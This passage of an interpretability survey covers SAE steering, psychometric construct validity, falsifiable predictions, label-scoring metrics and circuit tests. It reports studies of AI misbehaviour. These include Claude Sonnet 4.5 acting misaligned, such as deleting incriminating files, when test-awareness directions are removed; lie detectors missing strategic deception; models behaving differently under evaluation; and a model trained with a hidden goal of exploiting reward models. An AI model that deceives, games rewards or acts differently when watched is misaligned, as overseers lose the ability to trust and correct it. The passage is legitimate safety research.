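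### Features that respond to the input and features that change the output

Arad and colleagues think sparse autoencoders did badly at steering partly because researchers picked the wrong kind of feature. They distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the input text, from output features, which affect the text the model generates.

To tell them apart, they first multiply the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on that list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, and compute how much this quantity rises:

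(1 − r/V) × p

One layer-8 feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Weak steering with it had no noticeable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

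In both Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues studied, input features were most common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Those that did often promoted words that go with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

The "primary" feature would fail a test of whether steering makes the model write about primary things, because the model repeats "school" instead. That repetition makes sense if later layers use the direction as a sign that the current word is "primary", since "school" often comes next. A failed steering test may therefore mean that the researchers predicted the wrong behaviour, even though the label correctly describes what the feature responds to.

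Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The SAE score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came before any filtering. Their rerun with all the features scored 0.293 and 0.387, possibly because they had sampled different instructions or because the judge's ratings were unstable. Filtering raised those scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. It also removed concepts whose features had low output scores, whereas the scores they quote for other methods cover all concepts.

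In a separate experiment, filtering features by output score improved steering, while keeping random subsets of the same size brought no significant gain. The output score therefore helps find features that steer well. But it selects features for their effect on the output, so good steering afterwards is weak evidence about what the features mean.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found more encouraging evidence for labels. They labelled features using users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. A feature was labelled "baseball", for example, if it was active on an unusually large share of the words in posts with that tag. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected features by Arad and colleagues' output score, but omitting this step made only a modest difference. So when a carefully labelled feature responds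 to a topic, steering with it often makes the model write about that topic too. Most of the labels were plain subjects, and it is less clear that the same would hold for something like honesty.

### Attempts to refute "reasoning" features

Several groups have identified features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and found that steering with them made models reason at greater length or with more confidence. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that many such features detect words that are common in reasoning, such as "wait" and "let". Steering with a "wait" feature could change a model's writing by making it use "wait" more often, even if the feature has nothing to do with how the model reasons.

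They also give a reason why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose an activation from reasoning text has a component of size 1 along a "wait" direction. The other components that distinguish reasoning also have a total size of 1, but are spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. With a penalty of λ times the size of each feature value z, the best z is the component minus λ/2, or zero if the component is smaller than λ/2. If λ/2 is 0.3, the "wait" feature keeps a value of 0.7, while nearly all of the other 100 drop to zero. This example assumes a perfect dictionary of perpendicular directions, so it shows how the problem could arise, not that it does in real SAEs.

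Ma and colleagues tested whether inserting certain tokens into ordinary text could activate features associated with reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text, and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. This significantly increased the activity of 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

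They tested 248 of the remaining features by using Gemini 3 Pro to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detected, along with counterexamples. Some counterexamples were passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that should leave it inactive. None of the features met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

A feature could fail these strict criteria and still partly track reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that a model might spread information about reasoning across many features. But their results undermine the original label for the features they tested, whether or not steering seemed to confirm it.

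Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems was 26.7% without steering, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. This isn't strong evidence against the labels, because the steering strength was twice the feature's maximum activation and could have impaired the model whatever the feature meant. They treat the experiment as supplementary, and argue that steering doesn't reliably indicate whether a feature encodes reasoning.

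### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The meaning of a direction can also matter to a safety assessment, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to act unethically, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. More than 80% of the time, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. The model took a misaligned action in none of the scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%.

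Anthropic's researchers suspected that awareness of being tested was partly responsible. They chose 14 directions that might represent it and, in separate runs, subtracted each one at every token. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One was the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation for "The following is a real scenario".

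Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often, but the effect on its actions varied. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or was between 1 and 5%, and the highest rate was 8 to 9%. The roughly 8% that Google DeepMind quotes is therefore the largest effect among the 14, and it represents only eight or nine responses.

One possible explanation is that any strong steering makes the model behave worse. Anthropic checked this by subtracting ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of tests less than the chosen ones did and produced no misaligned actions. However, the researchers scaled the directions from prompt pairs differently, and according to Google DeepMind, one of those directions gave the best result, so the random features were not an exact control for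 the 8% figure.

Another possibility is that steering impaired the model's reasoning. The researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effect without serious damage, and they excluded garbled responses, but milder damage could have remained. In one scenario, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that skipping this discussion is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. In another scenario, the steered model stated that it was violating a data policy but went ahead.

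A more serious alternative is that the vector carried more than awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind points out that Sonnet 4.5 might never have acted misaligned on its own, and that concepts related to misalignment in the vector might have caused the behaviour. Its researchers doubt this happened but think it is important to check. They also ask whether the model's "evaluation awareness" might really be awareness that a scenario is fictional.

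Anthropic raises the same concern about misalignment and says it can't definitively rule out this explanation. It considers the explanation less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the passages that activate the SAE features don't seem to be about ethics. This is somewhat reassuring, but a direction can include associations that the prompts never state. If training taught the model to connect tests with ethical conduct, the activation for a prompt about testing might also partly represent ethical conduct.

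If the direction represented only the model's awareness of being tested, the 8% is a rough estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it took these scenarios to be real. If the direction also promoted ethical conduct, subtracting it made the model less ethical, and the 8% is a poor guide to what the unaltered model would do. Researchers could change the model's behaviour with only a partial understanding of the direction, but they need to know what it represents to use the new rate as a measurement of the model's alignment.

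In 50 other scenarios, about sabotaging research, the model mentioned being tested every time, and subtracting the directions raised misaligned actions from zero to at most a few. Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and misaligned actions stayed at zero after the subtraction. If subtracting the directions simply promoted misconduct, it would probably have had some effect there too, so this result is slight evidence against that explanation. But the financial-crime scenarios may just have been less likely to elicit misconduct.

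A model organism would allow a more direct check. The researcher Tim Hua describes training several that act differently under evaluation. Researchers can steer such a model during a test and see whether it returns to the behaviour it learned to show outside tests or does something else.

Anthropic also looked for evidence that the model uses these features without steering. Four of the SAE features had become more active on tests of misalignment during training. The researchers then collected 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, which still sometimes misbehaved. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features predicted which ones were misaligned slightly better than chance. This is the right kind of evidence for the claim that the model uses the features, but Anthropic says they explain only a small part of the variation and that it doesn't yet understand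 the mechanism. For instance, recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

### What steering adds to other evidence

A steering result alone identifies what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle", a direction that changes behaviour on the prompts tested. Before saying that the model represents the concept, they would want evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of text and, ideally, that the intervention combines with the model's other computations as the concept would predict. One behaviour may also have several handles. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features whose directions are similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so good steering doesn't show which of them the model itself uses.

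Steering is more informative when researchers also know when the feature is active. A label based on text can reflect a quirk of the dataset, and so can the high label scores that Heap and colleagues got from random networks. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering confirms the label, because steering is a causal experiment and doesn't depend on that dataset. This is a good reason to doubt that the feature's link to baseball exists only in Stack Exchange posts. But successful steering doesn't show whether the feature stands for baseball, sport in general or a handful of words, since steering with a feature for any of these could make the model write about baseball.

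Comparing against steering with a random direction of the same size helps to rule out effects that come from making a large change to the model's activations, but not effects that come from unwanted content in the chosen direction. Subtracting a feature where it is normally active comes closer to testing whether the model uses it than adding it where it is normally inactive, provided that the change stays within the feature's usual range.

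The strength of the evidence also depends on which behaviour researchers look for. Steering with almost any direction related to a topic would make the model talk about that topic more, so this effect is weak evidence for what a particular feature means. If the researchers had predicted in advance that the "primary" feature would make the model say "school", the result would have been much better evidence for their account of the feature.

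## Construct validity and what psychometrics offers

A probe can score well by detecting a word, an edit can work in a layer that never held the fact, and steering can raise an honesty rating by making answers more formal. In each case, the score measures something other than what the researchers wanted to know. Psychologists have faced the same problem for decades in psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental qualities such as intelligence. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

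### Qualities that no single observation defines

An employer can check whether a test predicts job performance by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job. Psychologists call that later performance a criterion. Intelligence and anxiety have no criterion that everyone would accept. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) imagines checking a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. In the example, the psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because he straightened a blotter on the desk, but the patient's test answers might be just as good a sign of rigidity. Cronbach and Meehl call qualities like rigidity constructs, meaning attributes that psychologists suppose people have and expect to affect their test scores.

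In the main example in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests", scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough to predict sweaty palms, but it doesn't show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition. The paper then adds more evidence. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If X measured ambition, its correlations with class and career aims should have been higher.

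In Cronbach and Meehl's view, a construct gets its meaning from what they call a nomological network, the set of laws that connects it to observations and to other constructs. Psychologists test a measure by checking predictions derived from the network, including predictions that two things will be unrelated.

A nomological network can start from a poor criterion. People first judged temperature by touch, and early thermometers were credible because they roughly agreed with it. But thermometers gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points, and physicists later explained why mercury expands when heated. After that, disagreement with touch was no longer a reason to reject a thermometer.

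Mechanistic understanding is also a construct, but it is an attribute of researchers and their account, not of the model. A proxy task is a test for it, and one good score is like the single correlation with sweaty palms. A network for understanding might include the predictions that researchers with a correct account will beat baselines on several different kinds of task, that they will do worse if someone secretly replaces their account with a wrong one, and that their success won't depend mainly on their skill at writing prompts. Model organisms could serve as the rough first criterion, since researchers know part of the answer.

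### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

Messick (1995) is a standard reference for two general threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may depend on something outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance).

Google DeepMind gives an example of the first threat. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning, could miss strategic deception, the kind of lie that matters most, and still do very well on a benchmark that leaves it out.

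Google DeepMind uses this example to illustrate Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. To see how the two problems are connected, suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and in 90 of them the model's reasoning includes an admission. Detector A flags only admissions. Detector B relies on some other sign and catches 70% of lies, with or without an admission. Neither raises false alarms.

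| | Lies caught on the benchmark | Lies caught when the model never admits lying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | 90% | 0% |
| Detector B | 70% | 70% |

A team that keeps the higher-scoring detector will keep A. The gap in the benchmark existed before anyone optimised for it, but the more detectors the team tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits the gap. Cronbach and Meehl describe the equivalent problem with coaching. If coaching improves both pupils' test scores and their schoolwork, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability, but if only the scores improve, it is a poor one.

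Google DeepMind advises researchers to ask regularly how a proxy could diverge from what they care about, and to test on different data. This helps with omissions that somebody thinks of, but less with behaviours of future models that nobody has seen.

SHIFT's success on the biographies illustrates the second threat. If the score is supposed to measure whether researchers found the model's concept of gender, the part of the score they would also have achieved by deleting gendered words is irrelevant to the construct.

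Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate roughly how much of the variance in test scores comes from something other than what the test is meant to measure. If psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. Researchers could do the same with auditing games. Suppose teams' success at finding a hidden goal correlated at 0.80 with their success at getting secrets out of models by prompting alone. If understanding a mechanism doesn't include skill at prompting, at least 64% of the reliable variance in the teams' auditing scores would come from something other than understanding.

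### When the method drives the scores

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that both affect the score. To separate the two effects, psychologists have to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

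Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should give scores that correlate substantially.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of relationships among the traits should be similar whichever methods are used.

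They found that published data often failed even the second requirement. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, slightly less than the 0.14 between that test and their ratings of honesty. Classmates may have given the children they liked high ratings for everything.

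The same thing could happen with interpretability methods. Suppose researchers want to know which attention heads in a model are involved in deception and which in awareness of being tested. For each concept, they measure how accurately a probe can read it from each head's output, and how much the relevant behaviour changes when they patch in that head's output from another run. They then calculate how the four resulting scores correlate across heads. The numbers here are invented.

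| | Deception, probing | Test awareness, probing | Deception, patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test awareness, probing | 0.70 | | |
| Deception, patching | 0.35 | 0.30 | |
| Test awareness, patching | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The correlation of 0.35 between probing and patching scores for deception is much less impressive when compared with the rest of the table. Probing scores for deception correlate twice as strongly with probing scores for a different concept, and the correlation is 0.30 even when both the concept and the method differ. A researcher who looked only at deception would miss this and might report that two independent methods partly agree.

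To see how much each source contributes, suppose that every score is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all the scores, one for the concept, one for the method, and a remainder. If each score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores equals the variance of the parts they share. So:

common part = 0.30

concept = 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05

method = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

remainder = 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.40 = 0.25

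The method accounts for 40% of the variance and the specific concept for 5%. Perhaps probes do well on any head whose output contains a lot of information, and patching has a large effect on any head that strongly influences the answer.

The common part is harder to interpret. Both methods might favour the same heads for reasons unrelated to either concept, or the model might really use many of the same heads for both concepts. Campbell and Fiske mention this ambiguity in a study of hunger, thirst and sex drive in animals. The low correlation between probing and patching is also ambiguous. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the two methods may measure slightly different things. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two tests agree less than expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct.

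### What causes the score, and what it is for

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that psychologists have overemphasized correlations. In their view, a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a measure of vocabulary, since learning words doesn't affect foot size.

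For a proxy task to measure understanding in this sense, a more accurate account of the mechanism has to produce a higher score. AI researchers can sometimes test this directly by keeping the method the same and changing the account, whereas psychologists can't set a person's intelligence to a chosen level. Some editing experiments come close to this test. Hase and colleagues found that an edit's success hardly depended on where causal tracing had located the fact, so by this standard edit success is a poor measure of whether researchers know that location. Relearning is a better test because its results did depend on where Guo and colleagues made the edit.

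The requirement that the attribute exist is also a problem for proxy tasks. If knowledge of a model's parts, of their roles and of their organisation can vary independently, "understanding" may not be a single quantity that a score could track. It would then be better to measure each kind of knowledge separately.

The psychometrician Michael Kane instead treats validation as an argument for a particular interpretation or use of a score. Whoever proposes it has to set out the steps from the score to the conclusion and give evidence for each. Suppose a probe catches 95% of the harmful prompts in a test set. This result could be good support for a company's plan to use the probe as a filter, provided the company shows that its users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that it can tolerate the errors. The same result could give almost no support to researchers' claim that they understand how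 the model recognises harm. They have to show much more, including that the model uses the information the probe reads and that they know what later layers do with it.

Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the test, while Kane treats it as a property of what people do with the score. Kane's approach is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a tool. Borsboom's addresses more directly whether success shows understanding, because it requires that the understanding contributed to the success.

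### Measurement theory in AI research

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought construct validity into research on the fairness of computer systems in 2021, and Bean and colleagues applied it to language-model benchmarks in 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that benchmark scores matter only as estimates of capabilities, and that researchers should therefore analyse them with the formal models psychologists use. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's approach in particular.

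*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's matrix to 56 benchmarks. It ranks AI models by score on each benchmark, then checks whether the rankings agree more closely between benchmarks meant to measure the same concept than between benchmarks meant to measure different ones. Models from the same family tend to have similar scores, which could make the evidence look stronger than it is, so the paper accounts for this.

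The Mechanistic Validity framework, a website with a taxonomy dated May 2026, applies similar ideas to claims about circuits. Its main pages name no author, so its verdicts carry no authority beyond the reasons and sources it gives. Its pages are also not always consistent. *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached the highest verdict, "validated", but the index of case studies gives that verdict to two results about toy models.

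The Mechanistic Validity framework is used to judge a claim about a circuit in five areas: whether the circuit is a coherent concept, whether the measurements are trustworthy, whether the evidence shows that the circuit performs the function claimed for it, whether the result holds elsewhere, and whether the researchers' description fits their evidence. According to the framework's *Verdicts*, a claim can rank no higher than its weakest area allows, however strong the evidence is in the others.

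Its most detailed example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the task with Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues also used. In 2022, Wang and colleagues credited the model's success at this task to 26 attention heads, which detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, the gap between the model's scores for the two names was 3.10, or 87% of the intact model's gap of 3.56.

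Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates this claim "causally suggestive", the second of five levels, and "approaching" the third. It accepts that ablating the heads damages the behaviour and that the heads alone can mostly reproduce it, but cites later work in which the 87% fell below 50% with other kinds of ablation. Its main reservation is about discriminant validity. It found no systematic test of whether ablating the same heads also damages other abilities, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. If it does, the heads may be general-purpose components rather than a circuit for this task. The case study could fill in only one of the twelve cells in a table that crosses three circuits with four tasks.

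Even that cell contains a mistake. It lists an 87% drop from ablating the circuit, but 87% is how much the circuit preserves when everything else is ablated, and the two figures need not match. The page also estimates an overlap of 0.61 between the heads found by patching and those found by analysing the weights. It cites no source for this estimate and acknowledges that nobody has reported a systematic comparison.

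The verdict is still plausible because it depends mainly on which tests are missing, not on these two numbers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result from a checklist that its auditing tool applied to a toy explanation of the same behaviour. The explanation met most of the criteria for a minimal circuit, but it failed the checks for whether the search would find the same circuit from different starting points or after breaking ties differently when removing components.

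### Whether there is enough theory to validate anything

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a test can be publicly validated only if the people who use it accept roughly the same network of laws, a condition interpretability researchers may not be able to meet. If one psychologist counts only physical assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it is invalid. Interpretability researchers disagree about understanding in much the same way. Some define it as the ability to predict and control a model, and they will accept evidence that is rejected by those who want a correct account of the model's parts.

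The lack of theory also makes failures hard to interpret. In the dispute over DeepMind's SAE probes, for example, a more developed theory would have predicted whether a good dictionary should produce better probes.

Psychologists have had the same difficulty. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Psychologists mention construct validity much more often than they quantify it, and AI researchers could easily do the same.

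One reply is that a new construct doesn't need much theory. Cronbach and Meehl expected early networks to have few connections and to grow as research continued. But they also warned that a researcher whose predictions keep failing can't use this as an excuse to go on claiming that the test measures the construct.

Researchers can still validate proxy tasks for claims narrower than mechanistic understanding. For example, they can test the claim that a method finds goals that further training has given a model. This requires no agreed theory of understanding, because they can build models with known goals and count how often the method finds them. The known goal is a criterion, like job performance for an employer validating a hiring test.

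Proxy tasks are supposed to provide evidence about future systems, for which no criterion exists yet. Cronbach and Meehl noticed a similar limit in psychology. A counsellor who has to predict how someone will behave in an unfamiliar situation can't look up the correlation between a test and behaviour in that situation, and has to rely on a more general construct such as anxiety. Likewise, someone who expects a method to work on a very different model needs some idea of why it worked on the model it was tested on.

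A construct can be much more specific than "understanding". Knowing where a model looks up a fact is one example, and researchers already agree on several of its consequences. For instance, an edit at the right place should carry over to new questions and resist relearning better than the same edit elsewhere. If a method passed such tests, that would be good evidence that its users knew where the lookup happens in that model, even if they disagreed about whether knowing this counts as understanding the model.

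## Demanding predictions that could turn out false

Researchers can test an explanation of how a model works without agreeing on a theory of understanding. They can require the explanation to yield predictions that would probably fail if it were wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper called these risky predictions. Many proxy tasks don't meet this standard, because a method can pass them almost as easily with a wrong explanation as with a correct one.

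### What makes a prediction diagnostic

Suppose a researcher labels a neuron "years between 2000 and 2003", an example from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). The label predicts that the neuron will be active on "2002". But the label "four-digit numbers" predicts this too, so the result wouldn't help her choose between them. The labels make different predictions for "1998" and "4500", so those are the inputs to test.

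A prediction also has to be specific enough to turn out false. In a large collection of automatically written neuron labels, Huang and colleagues found that over 30% contained the phrase "related to". If a neuron labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" is active on "oregano", a researcher can count that as a success. If it isn't, she can decide that oregano isn't closely related enough. Popper made the same complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis, which he thought its supporters could adjust to explain anything.

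Finally, the researcher has to fix the prediction before she sees the result. Suppose she is looking for a feature that is more active when a model lies, and she accepts any difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time. If she names one irrelevant feature beforehand, it has a 5% chance of passing. If she checks 100 irrelevant features and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and large SAEs have millions of features she could check.

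In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) fixed every method, control and decision rule before reading the test data, and analysed each test set only once. All three methods produced statistics that looked favourable, but in the three main models none of them held up against its control.

Such rules help only if researchers follow them. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that compares a project's plan with its code and reruns the experiments. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them done by AI agents. Over 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility. Many of the problems were mundane, such as missing software packages, so the figure doesn't mean 90% of the findings were wrong. But in one project, the reported correlation for a circuit was 0.66 and the correlation in the rerun was 0.72, because the original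 run had used only some of the examples.

### Whether predicting a result counts for more than fitting it

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters that a hypothesis comes before the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes later suggested that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what makes the hypothesis stronger.

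Patrick Maher supported Whewell's side with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin flips, writes down the results and guesses that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down the same sequence of 100 heads and tails before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person's hundredth guess more. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

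Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The two people's guesses about the next flip then seem about equally credible, although only one of them predicted the earlier results. Lange concluded that what matters is whether something connects the cases, and that a successful prediction is often a sign that something does.

Deborah Mayo uses a more general criterion, on which a test is severe to the extent that a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if the hypothesis were false. For example, a teacher who calculates a class's average score from the students' results bases her claim entirely on data she already had, but the claim could not fit those data if it were false. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) similarly suggests that fitting a theory to known results is a bad method only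 when the scientist does nothing to avoid fitting noise.

Fitting known results can even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who already has a hypothesis may be tempted to fake data that support it. Data that existed before the hypothesis are less open to suspicion of such fraud. Dellsén thinks this advantage can coexist with the advantages of prediction.

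On most of these views, a prediction's timing matters as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method. That sign is especially useful in interpretability because readers rarely know how many features, layers and prompts a researcher tried. A result that was already known can still support an account if rival accounts can't explain it. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but it was still good evidence for his theory because Newton's did not readily account for it.

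### Scoring a label by the activations it predicts

The label on a neuron or an SAE feature can be tested this way because it implies when the neuron or feature should be active. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some text, then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Half of the text came from passages where the neuron was most active, and half was chosen at random.

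Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they used a language model to write sentences containing things that the label covers, and they searched a large body of text for other strings that activated the neuron. They then calculated:

precision = share of the strings covered by the label that activate the neuron

recall = share of the strings activating the neuron that the label covers

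Average precision was 0.64, so 36% of the strings that fit a label didn't activate its neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so the labels missed half of the strings that did activate their neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The labels still contained information, since their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero.

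Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score from GPT-4. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "2000 and 2001", which is wrong about one of the two years. This error would lower GPT-4's score only if one of the five random passages contained "2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains it, the chance of this is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 0.05%, so the label would almost always look perfect.

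*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that many ways of scoring labels have this problem. In its example, a neuron is active on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column of the table gives intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

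| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU picks out the correct label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for 18 metrics. In the missing-labels test, they start with the correct concept and randomly remove half of its examples, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add random inputs as examples until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A good metric should give the altered concept a lower score in both cases. To pass, it had to do so for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations.

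| Result | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Fail when the concept is too narrow | Precision, difference in mean activation, two others |
| Fail when the concept is too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on half top-activating and half random inputs |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation |

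Two other metrics gave inconclusive results. Some popular methods failed. One is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits, which measures only recall. The correlation that Bills and colleagues used would have passed on purely random inputs, but it failed because half of their inputs came from the top activations. "Scaling Monosemanticity" used rank correlation with a similar sampling method, and that combination also failed.

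Most failures happen because neurons and features are rarely active. Suppose 10 inputs out of 100,000 activate a feature, and a label covers those 10 inputs and 10 others. Its accuracy is 99.99%, almost the same as for a perfect label, but its IoU is only 0.5. Passing both tests doesn't make a metric reliable, but a metric that fails can give a high score to a label whose predictions are often wrong.

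### Unit tests for circuits

Claims about circuits can be too broad in the same way. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) introduced statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* (ICML 2026) proposed four "mechanistic unit tests" that focus on whether an effect is specific to the claimed mechanism.

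Suppose researchers claim that a circuit recognises negative film reviews, because ablating it makes the model classify "The film was dull" as positive. The unit tests would ask the following:

- **Does the effect survive irrelevant rewrites?** Ablating the circuit should have the same effect on "I found the movie dull".
- **Does it disappear on matched negatives?** "The film was not dull" contains the same key word but isn't a negative review, so the circuit should not treat it as one.
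- **Does the intervention avoid off-target damage?** The model should still be able to do unrelated tasks, such as answering questions about geography.
- **Does the circuit beat cheap baselines?** It should do better than, for example, an equal number of components chosen only because they respond to the word "dull".

Stronger interventions usually have larger effects and do more damage, so the proposal also involves plotting effect against damage at different strengths. If two interventions change the target behaviour equally, the one that does much less damage elsewhere is more specific.

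The paper uses a controlled case study and a pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, to show how evidence about the target behaviour alone can miss a mechanism's dependence on particular words or its failure to handle negation. The pilot is too small to indicate how often published circuits have these faults. The paper proposes its tests for refuting claims about mechanisms, not for discovering mechanisms.

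### A hidden goal with a known answer

Auditing games test whether researchers can form a correct hypothesis when they don't know what they are looking for. In the 2025 game, Marks and colleagues gave a model the goal of pleasing the reward models that score its answers, even by exploiting their flaws. They taught the model about a set of made-up flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. They tested the prediction that a model with the general goal would also exploit the flaws it had only read about, and the model did. The prediction should have failed if the model had merely learned a list of habits.

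Four teams investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the goal, using a mixture of SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it did not find the goal.

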